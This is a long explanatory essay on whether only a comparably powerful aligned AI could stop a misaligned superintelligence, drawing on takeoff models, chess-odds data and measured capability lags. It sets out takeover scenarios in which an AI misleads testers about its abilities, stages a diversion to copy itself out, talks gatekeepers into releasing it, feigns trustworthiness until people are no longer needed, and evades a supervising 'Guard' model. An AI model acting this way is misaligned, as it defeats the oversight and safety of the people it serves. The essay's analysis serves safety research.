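# Whether only an aligned AI of comparable power can stop a misaligned superintelligence

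## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. One long-standing position in the field is that if an AI much more capable than people worked against their interests, only another AI of similar power that was on humanity's side could protect them. Those who hold this position think human institutions would fail because armies and security teams would be too slow and the plans they had made beforehand would not work. Writers have made versions of this case since at least 2001, first in plans for an AI that would guard the whole world, and more recently as a reason to build powerful AI quickly.

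Researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject, and aligned if it reliably does what the people it serves intend, or what is good for them. In those terms the argument has four steps:

1. A misaligned AI that could improve itself would outpace any defense that people operate.
2. Defenses that people had prepared beforehand would not hold against it either.
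3. Only another AI of similar ability could match it.
4. So an aligned AI must exist in time, either to fight the misaligned one or to prevent it.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that somebody will eventually build a dangerous AI unless another AI stops them. If governments banned dangerous AI and enforced the ban, nobody would build the misaligned system and the world would not need a defender, even if all the other premises were true. And a sound argument that an aligned AI is needed would not be evidence that anyone knows how to build one.

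### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain, including strategy and research. An AI that proves theorems better than any mathematician but plans military campaigns no better than a competent officer is not a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the gap between a superintelligence and people could be like the gap between people and frogs or fieldmice. They conclude that the only chance to stop an AI determined to thwart humanity would come before it became superintelligent.

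Rendall and colleagues say an AI could come to have the wrong goals through reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it. The reward is a stand-in for what the trainers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways of earning it. Trainers also see what a system does much better than they see why, and many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training. The resulting AI could do enormous harm without being hostile, by taking resources that people need. The term "aligned" is ambiguous, since what people intend may differ from what is good for them. An AI that carried out one general's plan of conquest would be aligned with the general and a danger to everyone else. A "defender AI" is an aligned AI that people use to detect, resist or stop a misaligned one.

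Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, so that progress feeds on itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), traces the idea to a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good reasoned, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom models the speed of the process as a fraction:

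rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of getting a further gain. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, every gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next one. If effort grows in proportion to ability and recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to ability, ability grows only linearly. Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion therefore depends on recalcitrance, which nobody has measured for systems more advanced than today's.

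Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A fast takeoff leaves no time to respond, so humanity's fate depends on preparations already in place. The argument therefore has to treat defenses prepared in advance separately from those that people operate.

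Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, measures takeoff by economic growth instead. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one, partly because a slightly worse version of a useful invention usually comes first. A takeoff that is slow in this sense could still be over in a few years, but it would give defenders strong AI of their own before the strongest systems arrived.

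An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it is superior enough to get its way against all others combined, which is a high bar. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, Christiano noted that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still have only a modest fraction of world output if it became 10,000 times more productive. He thought very fast changes in capability would give an AI project a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. Another participant gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and local rebels were responsible for much of the conquest, and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit human factions too.

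The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may also be much harder than destruction. An AI could wreck civilization, and itself in the process, without ever being able to rule, so a defender has to guard against destruction as well as conquest.

The last term, the offense-defense balance, compares the effort needed to attack with the effort needed to defend against that attack. The balance differs between domains, and forecasts of how AI will affect it conflict. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect AI to favor attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons, but the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence. A weaker defender may hold out where defense is easier, but may need to be more capable than its opponent just to survive where attack is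 easier.

### Three early guardians

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out a full version of the case in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), written at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his scenario, each new superintelligence becomes the operating system of its own community. Most of these AIs are good, but as more are created, one will eventually be an aggressor that consumes everyone who is not already behind another superintelligence's defenses. If those defenses were perfect, however, nobody could rescue the inhabitants of a community whose rulers tortured them.

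The remedy was the "Sysop Scenario", in which a friendly superintelligence would become the underlying operating system for the whole Solar System. It would mostly leave people alone. They could do anything with the matter they controlled, but someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at another person's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky offered this as a guess about what a benevolent AI would choose. He acknowledged that there would be no reason for a Sysop if someone showed that the two problems did not arise or that a Sysop would not help.

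In the same text, Yudkowsky defended the premise missing from the four steps, that humanity could not give up AI. He argued that computing power would keep growing and bring the technology within reach of noncompliant nations, then factions, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He was more cautious about whether attack or defense would have the advantage. Attack had outrun defense during the twentieth century, but at the limit of technology, he wrote, "It could go either way." The case for a Sysop holds in both situations, because one aggressor is enough to start a war if attack has the advantage, and torturers are safe from attack if defense does.

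*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a broader concept, the singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. On a mailing list in the late 1990s, Bostrom had suggested that one possible goal for a singleton was for humans and their successors to pursue their own ends without coercion. A friendly superintelligence could be a singleton. It would stop arms races and solve other coordination problems, perhaps so unobtrusively that people would hardly notice it in daily life. Bostrom also recognized that the whole civilization goes bad if a singleton does, whereas a state that goes bad can be overtaken or invaded by its neighbors, and its people can emigrate.

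A democratic world republic would also count as a singleton, which weakens the concept's support for the four-step argument, because if a political institution could do the guarding, the guardian need not be an AI. The link to AI comes from the claim that a singleton might arise if an agency with a decisive lead in AI used that lead to keep everyone else from catching up. *Superintelligence* later supplied the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead of that size.

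In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that nobody had any idea how to build Yudkowsky's friendly superintelligence. He proposed to gain time with a system only "somewhat" above the human level, though the gap he suggested was large, like the one between humans and apes. The AI Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a massive contingent of robots. Its programming would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals, from rapidly raising its own intelligence, and from doing things that a strong majority of people would oppose. It would block technologies that threatened its mission, help abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel's journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considered a Nanny that would prevent radically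 superhuman AI forever.

The threat Goertzel described most vividly was a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training who team up with terrorists. An obvious objection to his proposal is that the Nanny might not recognize a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it. Goertzel replied by comparing the Nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. That comparison is fair for unaided human builders like these, but not for builders who have an AI as good as the Nanny. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had a different worry, that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, building a Nanny first would gain much less time than Goertzel hoped.

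In all these plans, the guardian works mainly by being in place before a misaligned superintelligence exists. The plans therefore concern prevention (a single decisive step of this kind later became known as a "pivotal act") and help little in judging how a fight between an aligned AI and an equally powerful misaligned one would go.

### Only such an AI, or something less

The strong claim is that only an aligned AI of comparable power can protect humanity. A single workable alternative would refute it, so evidence for it has to cover all the alternatives. A very fast takeoff would support the premise about human speed. Repeated failures of well-prepared defenses against AI attackers that invent new methods would support the premise about preparation. Neither would show that a defender has to match the attacker's power, because that would take evidence from contests between AIs of unequal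 ability.

A milder view is that AI is one necessary part of defense, along with people, institutions and physical safeguards. The strong claim implies this view, but the milder view could be true even if the strong claim is false. Yudkowsky described a similar possibility in 2001, saying that even without a Sysop, friendly AIs working as researchers would tend to advance defensive technologies ahead of offensive ones. In a 2007 talk, which a participant in Grace's discussion transcribed, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro said that humans probably could not monitor AIs that think faster and more powerfully, "but AIs could monitor AIs." He had in mind a large population of AIs and humans under a common constitution, with no single guardian. A natural way to test the milder view would be to compare how well human teams with and without AI help defend against the same AI attacks. William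 MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse indirectly support the milder view in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they argue that the world would have to make decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to. Their argument gives a reason to want AI help but doesn't establish how capable the AI must be.

Someone who thinks a somewhat weaker AI is enough has to reject the third step outright. The important measurement is then how steeply a defender's chances fall as its capability lag grows. Capability lag is the time by which the defender's AI trails the strongest misaligned one. Greater numbers, more computing power and control of physical infrastructure might make up for some of the lag. The effect of a lag could well differ by domain. A defender a few months behind might keep computer networks secure by finding and patching flaws first, but still lose to an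 engineered pathogen, because vaccines take time to make and distribute however clever their designer is.

Finally, prevention might need no advanced AI at all. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003) said Yudkowsky's institute had made a fundamental error by failing to recognize the importance of politics in making AI safe. Rendall and colleagues review proposals that include international restrictions on superintelligence and a worldwide moratorium on frontier development. The relevant evidence is mostly about whether states can verify that others are complying, whether they would accept the necessary monitoring, and how much computing power a dangerous system requires. The concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan gives regulators an obvious place to start. But Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let actors build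 superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. If they are right, a ban could work for years and then stop working, and the case for an aligned defender would then depend on what people had done in the meantime.

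## Why human defenders might be too slow and too easily outplanned

The argument's first two steps are that a self-improving AI would outpace people and that the defenses people had prepared would fail. These steps depend on two separate advantages. The AI might think much faster than people, which would give it more time to plan between events. It might also have greater strategic depth, meaning that it finds better plans and foresees more of what its opponents will do. An AI could have either advantage without the other. A fast but mediocre planner would still make ordinary mistakes. People facing a brilliant planner that worked at human speed would have time to confer, call for help or cut the power.

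### The arithmetic of speed

If an AI thinks k times as fast as a person, it can do the equivalent of k × T hours of human thinking during a human response that takes T hours. If defenders need 72 hours to notice an intrusion, assemble the right people and agree on what to do, the AI has the equivalent of 72 × k hours to think.

| Speed of the AI relative to a person | Thinking time it gets in 72 hours | Time it needs for 72 hours of thought |
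|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 150 days | 86 minutes |
| 200 times | 600 days | 22 minutes |
| 2,400 times | nearly 20 years | 108 seconds |

These speeds come from AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In it, 300,000 copies of one AI work at about 50 times human speed, and a successor does a century of thinking in six months, or about 200 times human speed. Vitalik Buterin quotes the figure of 2,400 in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), while objecting that everyone else's defenses would improve too. All three figures are guesses about systems that nobody has built. If the guesses are right, the table still slightly understates the AI's advantage, because the defenders would have to sleep for part of the 72 hours.

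Governments are slower than emergency teams. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress can take several years to act, often for good reasons. An AI thinking at 50 times human speed would do 150 years of thinking during three years of legislating. Slow legislation matters because the rules on who may shut down a data center have to exist before an attack starts.

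The closest real example of machine thought on this scale comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years running continuously, or a mathematician 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The true total is probably lower, because OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the company moved many of the agents over from other problems partway through. It did so after nearly 100 agents had settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, or about seven months of a single agent's time.

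Agent-years measure how much thinking was done, not how fast. No agent in the project had a hundred years to follow one line of reasoning. OpenAI counted about 130 billion output tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Spread over 10,000 agents and 88 hours, that is about 41 tokens a second for each agent. AI 2027 assumes that people think at ten words a second, which would make the agents only roughly three times as fast as a person. Most of the project's power came from running so many agents at once. According to Live Science, company representatives told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. A misaligned AI that wanted 10,000 copies of itself would have to steal that much computing power, earn it, or persuade someone to provide it.

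Fast thinking is also unusually useful in mathematics, because the agents could check their ideas by reasoning and running code. Much of computer security is similar, since an attacker can look for flaws in a copy of the victim's software, try thousands of approaches in private and act over a network in milliseconds. Defenders who take 72 hours to respond cannot stop an attack that finishes in an hour.

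Defenders can respond faster by deciding beforehand what to do, and even by letting software act without human approval. But an attacker can study a fixed response and plan around it, and then the outcome depends on which side plans better.

### Losing to a better planner

Yudkowsky makes his best-known case for the second advantage in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. They argue that people would lose to an AI that is generally more competent than they are, just as they lose at chess to the program Stockfish. A club player can be sure of losing to Stockfish without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, nobody can say exactly how the AI would win, because predicting its moves would require being as good at reaching goals as it is.

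This reasoning makes the claim hard to test, because its proponents can dismiss any plan as one that a superintelligence would improve on. Asking how a weaker planner goes wrong is more useful.

People might not recognize the attack. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky gave the example of an air conditioner design sent back to the thirteenth century. Engineers of the time could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physics they did not know. An AI's plan could likewise depend on undiscovered facts about biology, computer hardware or human psychology. Yudkowsky allowed that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe. But its advantage grows with the complexity of the contest and with people's ignorance of it, and he thought people would be especially vulnerable to attacks on the human mind.

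People might also defend the wrong thing. Suppose an AI wants to copy itself onto outside computers. It could first commit a clumsy theft of money, so that the people who would have noticed odd network traffic are busy helping investigators freeze accounts and interview bank staff. Defenders judge a threat by the evidence they see, and a capable AI has some control over that evidence. Yudkowsky made the same point about testing, arguing that an AI that understands its situation can choose its behavior to mislead testers, even about how capable it is.

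In the worst case, the AI persuades the defenders to help it. An article in The Spectator describes a 2002 experiment by Yudkowsky in which a person played an AI shut in a box and had two hours of text chat to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. The gatekeepers had been warned that the "AI" was dangerous, and the player had nothing of value to offer them, but at least two opened the box anyway. This is weak evidence about real emergencies, because the gatekeepers knew that nothing terrible would follow. Still, the warning was not enough to protect them from a persuader with only human ability. In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI gains influence through ordinary office politics and lobbying, at which it is better than any human professional.

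Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* raises a good objection to this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some outcomes of natural selection are unpredictable "no matter how clever you are," yet they expect a superintelligence to quickly design new organisms and self-replicating factories. If some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, they should upset the AI's plans too.

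The objection is strongest against long plans. A ten-step plan in which each step has a 90 percent chance of working succeeds only about 35 percent of the time, and an AI that has to stay hidden may not get a second try. A better planner would still have an advantage, because it would choose shorter plans and keep alternatives ready, but people would have a fair chance of noticing something before the plan was complete. How much they notice depends partly on how much the AI has to do in the physical world.

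### Experiments, factories and shipping

Faster thinking does not speed up physical processes such as cell division or ocean shipping. An established chip factory needs roughly three to six months to turn raw material into finished processors, so an AI running at 50 times human speed could do 13 to 23 years of thinking while it waited for its first order. It could use that time to plan, but it would end up with no more chips than a customer who thinks more slowly.

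Even AI research is limited by the computing power available for experiments. In the AI 2027 scenario, 300,000 fast AI copies do as much thinking as 15 million human researchers, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50 times because they lack the computing power to test their ideas. Earlier in the scenario, a tenfold gain in algorithmic progress raises overall progress only about fivefold, since the supply of computing power grows at its normal rate. A smarter researcher may need fewer experiments, but still has to wait for their results.

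Manufacturing causes a longer delay. In AI 2027's more hopeful ending, AIs design robots at superhuman speed, but "the bottleneck is physical" because somebody has to buy and assemble equipment and then produce and move the robots. American factories build about a million cars a month. Converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, a useful but small workforce for a country of more than 300 million people.

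After that, the pace depends on how quickly robots can build more robots and factories. If the human economy stays the same size, an automated economy that starts at 1 percent of that size must double between six and seven times to match it. A modern car factory produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year, so AI 2027 takes one year as a plausible doubling time. At that rate, catching up would take six or seven years. But plants and insects can double in weeks, and if machines could double every four weeks, catching up would take about six months. The doubling time is uncertain, and it affects the outcome more than whether the AI thinks 50 or 200 times as fast as a person.

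People who expect a fast takeoff reply that physical limits come into play too late to prevent it. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes an intelligence explosion inside a data center. The AIs improve their own software and bypass most of the delays from construction and regulation, producing a building full of superintelligences "in a world which is otherwise unchanged." That seems right, but it also means that people would still be running the factories, power stations and armies when a superintelligence appeared.

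Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence could skip the factories. In his example, it emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order and persuades someone to mix the products. The proteins assemble into a microscopic factory, which builds further machines from common materials. If such a shortcut exists, a superintelligence could use its intelligence to gain physical power within days or weeks. Nobody has built anything like this factory. Engineers usually get a new machine to work by building it, watching it fail and changing the design. There is no evidence on how far a superintelligence could replace those trials with calculation, and much of the disagreement about whether people could hold out against one depends on this question.

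Physical limits also protect people better against conquest than against destruction. An AI trying to rule or replace humanity needs huge numbers of machines, but one trying to destroy humanity could use a pathogen, which copies itself and so needs no factory after its release.

### An attacker that depends on its victims

A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would lose its workforce. The post replies to Yudkowsky, who had written that losing to such an AI would look at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead." People run the power plants and make the spare parts. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Each stage has only a few companies, and much of the necessary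 skill exists only in the minds of engineers who learned it on the job. The post concludes that an AI with long-term goals would be committing suicide if it murdered all humans.

The AI might learn to do all of this work itself, but it could not be confident without practice, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could instead persuade or coerce the workers it needed, but they are numerous and live in many countries. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about surviving, but it would also have less reason to seize power. AI Impacts grants, however, that murder-suicide happens among people and could happen with AI.

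A critical reader replied under the post that the interesting question is how long an AI would need people, and that the post overlooks obvious ways to reduce that need. For example, the AI could use spare chips, since the world's data centers hold far more than one cautious AI would need to survive. Even if no chip lasted more than seven years, an AI thinking at 50 times human speed could do 350 years' worth of thinking in that time. Electricity is a more urgent problem, though solar panels and batteries could supply a small site.

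Yudkowsky and Soares appear to accept that a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first, according to The Spectator's account of their book. In AI 2027, the AI kills people only after its robots can run an economy without them. An AI that depends on people therefore has a reason to wait and appear trustworthy while they build the machines that will replace them. The delay helps people only if they notice the danger and withhold their help. Needing people also wouldn't stop an AI from taking control and keeping them at work.

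### What extra pieces are worth in chess

People would begin with nearly all the physical resources, so the outcome depends partly on how far resources can make up for weaker play. In chess, one can measure this by having the stronger player start with pieces missing, which is called playing at "odds." Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on a neural network, to play this way. By December 2025 the adapted versions had played more than a million games, and they often win from positions that are lost by textbook standards.

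The most careful test took place at a Jerusalem chess club in November 2025. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), 19 strong players competed against the Leela chess program for prize money, under conditions that ruled out cheating. In most games, the program started without a rook. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the program played at the pace of a blitz game, which gives each side only a few minutes. One home computer handled up to 12 games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports the results of an online challenge held a few months later, in which the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first qualified player who could beat the program over 30 consecutive blitz games. The program started without its queen and its opponent without a knight.

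| Handicap | Time for each human | Human opponents | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Club experts to international masters, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Mostly juniors | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | An international master and one other player | 2 wins |
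| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters from the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to win the prize. Two other grandmasters and at least nine international masters also tried at that time limit, but none reached an even score.

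The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that an extra rook makes a slow game against its program even for an international master rated about 2400, and that an extra knight does the same for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600. Without a handicap, neither would have a realistic chance. Weaker players had to play almost perfectly to win, even with the rook. Everyone who won a game had an accuracy score of at least 97 percent, and some players lost with scores above 90. The program kept the position complicated until its opponents overlooked something. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that playing against it "feels like playing chess while tired." The blunders seem to be the player's own, and people losing to a better planner outside chess might also think they were just making mistakes.

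The results also separate the effect of time from that of skill. In a 60-move game, the slow format gives a person two hours, 24 times as long as the five minutes in blitz. Leela Chess Zero estimates that at rook odds the extra time is worth about 600 rating points to strong human players. By the standard formula, a player with a 600-point advantage should score 97 percent. The estimate is rough because different people played in the two formats. In Kaufman's challenge, the program's performance also fell, by more than 100 points, when he added one second a move, although some of the players had also had more practice by then. Slowing an attack down can therefore help defenders about as much as a good deal of extra material.

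Some differences between chess and a real conflict favor the AI, and others favor humans. Both chess players see the whole board, and the pieces and their loyalties are fixed. A superintelligence could hide its actions, invent new technology and persuade people on the other side to help it. But the humans in these games had to play alone and could not unplug the computer. Their head start was also small compared with humanity's. By the usual piece values, a player who receives queen odds begins with only about 30 percent more material than the opponent, while a new AI in a data center would own almost nothing. The games therefore suggest only that a modest advantage in resources is not enough against a much better player who also has substantial resources. They don't show whether an overwhelming advantage would be enough.

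### What depends on speed and what on resources

An AI that planned no better than a good human hacker but thought 50 times as fast would win most contests in which both sides only have to think, write and send commands. It could find and exploit a software flaw before a security team had finished its first meeting, and change tactics every time the team reacted. Hiring more people would not close the gap, because 50 analysts cannot do 150 days of reasoning in three days if each step depends on the one before. Even a single copy of the AI on modest hardware would have this speed advantage. Defenders would need automatic systems that react as quickly, but the speed advantage alone is no reason to think those systems must be as intelligent as the attacker.

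The same AI would gain much less in a contest over territory, energy or industrial production. The number of copies it can run, the experiments it can perform and the robots it can build all depend on resources that people control at the start, and people could withhold those resources if they knew they should.

Superior planning weakens that protection, and it doesn't necessarily require vast resources. A single home computer was enough to beat grandmasters who had an extra rook. Outside chess, an AI could also use superior planning to gain resources, by persuading people to give it computing power, money and eventually factories. Human defenders are therefore in their strongest position while a misaligned AI still needs their help, but they may not know yet that there is a threat.

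## How far behind a defending AI can be

People could defend against a fast attacker with AI of their own, but the AI they trust might not be the strongest in existence. It could be an older model, or come from a company that gave up a lot of capability, speed or money to make its AI aligned, a loss known as the alignment tax. How much the resulting lag matters depends mostly on how fast AI is improving.

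### What a lag is worth

Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months, and that the defender's AI is as good today as the strongest misaligned AI was *L* months ago. The misaligned AI is then ahead by a factor of

capability ratio = 2^(L/d)

The formula needs a measure of capability. METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses the "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI completes half the time. According to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, the horizon was doubling roughly every seven months in July 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's current doubling time as 3.6 months.

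| Doubling time | Where the number comes from | Ratio for a 3-month lag | Ratio for a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Trend as of July 2025 | 1.35 | 1.9 |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 1.8 months | Twice the November 2026 pace | 3.2 | 12 |
| 1 month | A guess at rapid self-improvement | 8 | 90 |
| 0.36 months | Ten times the November 2026 pace | 320 | 270,000 |

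If the misaligned AI can do tasks that take an expert ten hours, then at the current pace of progress a defender 6.5 months behind can do tasks that take an expert nearly three hours. If recursive self-improvement cut the doubling time for task length to one month, the same defender could do only tasks that take less than seven minutes, so a lag that is harmless beforehand could become fatal.

The formula uses only the doubling time, the more robust part of METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR estimates the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

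A defending AI with a third of its opponent's time horizon might be nearly as skilled or much less skilled, depending on how long the two horizons are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

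METR's tasks are also tidy problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts built on them with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Defending a country is probably more like messy office work than a test problem. If so, the relevant doubling time is longer than 3.6 months, and a given lag puts the defender at less of a disadvantage.

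### The lags that exist now

Nobody can yet measure the lag between an aligned AI and a misaligned superintelligence. The best-studied substitute is the gap between closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days an open-weight model took to match a closed model's earlier score. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

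The gap in cybersecurity seems to be wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Barry reports that in October 2026 the leading open-weight model in this field, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute found a larger gap on long tasks than on narrow ones, which is a disadvantage for a defender that has to run a whole campaign.

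These numbers depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Which fields lag most can also depend on the test. In an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, GLM-5.2 was less far behind in cybersecurity than overall. Its cyber ability matched that of a closed model from February 2026, while its overall ability matched that of one from December 2025.

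Leading companies are closer to one another, but a single release can open a gap between them as wide as the one that separated them from open-weight models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 points, the closest Google had been to the lead since February. In the November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's next model, which put Google eight points behind. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found that open-weight models trailed by an average of eight points, or four months.

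Which side lags depends on where the misaligned AI comes from. If it were a modified open-weight model, defenders with the best closed models would start months ahead. A misaligned AI inside a leading company would be more dangerous, because defenders outside would have only the models that the company and its rivals had released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. The published lags therefore understate how far behind defenders outside the companies would be.

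### When AI speeds up AI research

If progress becomes *s* times as fast, the doubling time falls to *d*/*s* and the capability ratio is raised to the power *s*, so doubling the pace squares the ratio. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's own contribution to research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached that attribution.

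Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labor must increase to double the overall pace of AI progress. Progress comes partly from more computing power, so doubling its pace would require better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding those algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor grows, labor has to grow by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Because easy discoveries run out sooner at the higher pace, Cotra puts the current increase in labor at perhaps ten times. A defender without access to the AI that provides this increase would do its research with a fraction of the labor and would probably fall further behind.

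Whether the process will keep accelerating is less clear. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's findings strongly support the first link. The second is weaker because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back. The doubling rules out only the most extreme version of that worry. He concludes that an intelligence explosion "could go either way," but he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without one.

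In 2025, Forethought, the research group behind *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated a probability of about 60 percent that a takeoff driven only by better software would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would fit in more than ten. Fitting three years of progress into one year shortens a 3.6-month doubling time to 1.2 months. At that pace, a defender 6.5 months behind faces a ratio of 43. Fitting ten years into one gives the last row of the table. These ratios may be too high, because Forethought measured years of progress at the slower pace of the time.

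The gap would take a while to widen. Suppose the defender is 6.5 months behind, and each side doubles every 3.6 months until its own AI can take over AI research, then every month after that.

- When the misaligned AI reaches the threshold, the ratio is 3.5.
- Three months later it is about 16.
- When the defender reaches the threshold, after 6.5 months, it is 90.

From then on the ratio stays at 90 until the leader hits a limit and slows down. The defender then catches up, if it still exists. It therefore needs to survive only the period when it is far weaker, and its best chance to act is near the beginning.

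### From a gap in ability to a chance of losing

Chess players turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning with the Elo formula. If the stronger side's rating is higher by *D* points, then

weaker side's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With no gap, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. The weaker side's chance falls to 24 percent at a gap of 200 points, 9 percent at 400 and 1 percent at 800. Each additional 400 points divides the weaker side's odds by ten.

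*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) applied this formula to contests between AIs of unequal ability. A "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini", usually the more capable model, from getting past its supervision. The researchers took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers, and gave it separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each of four games.

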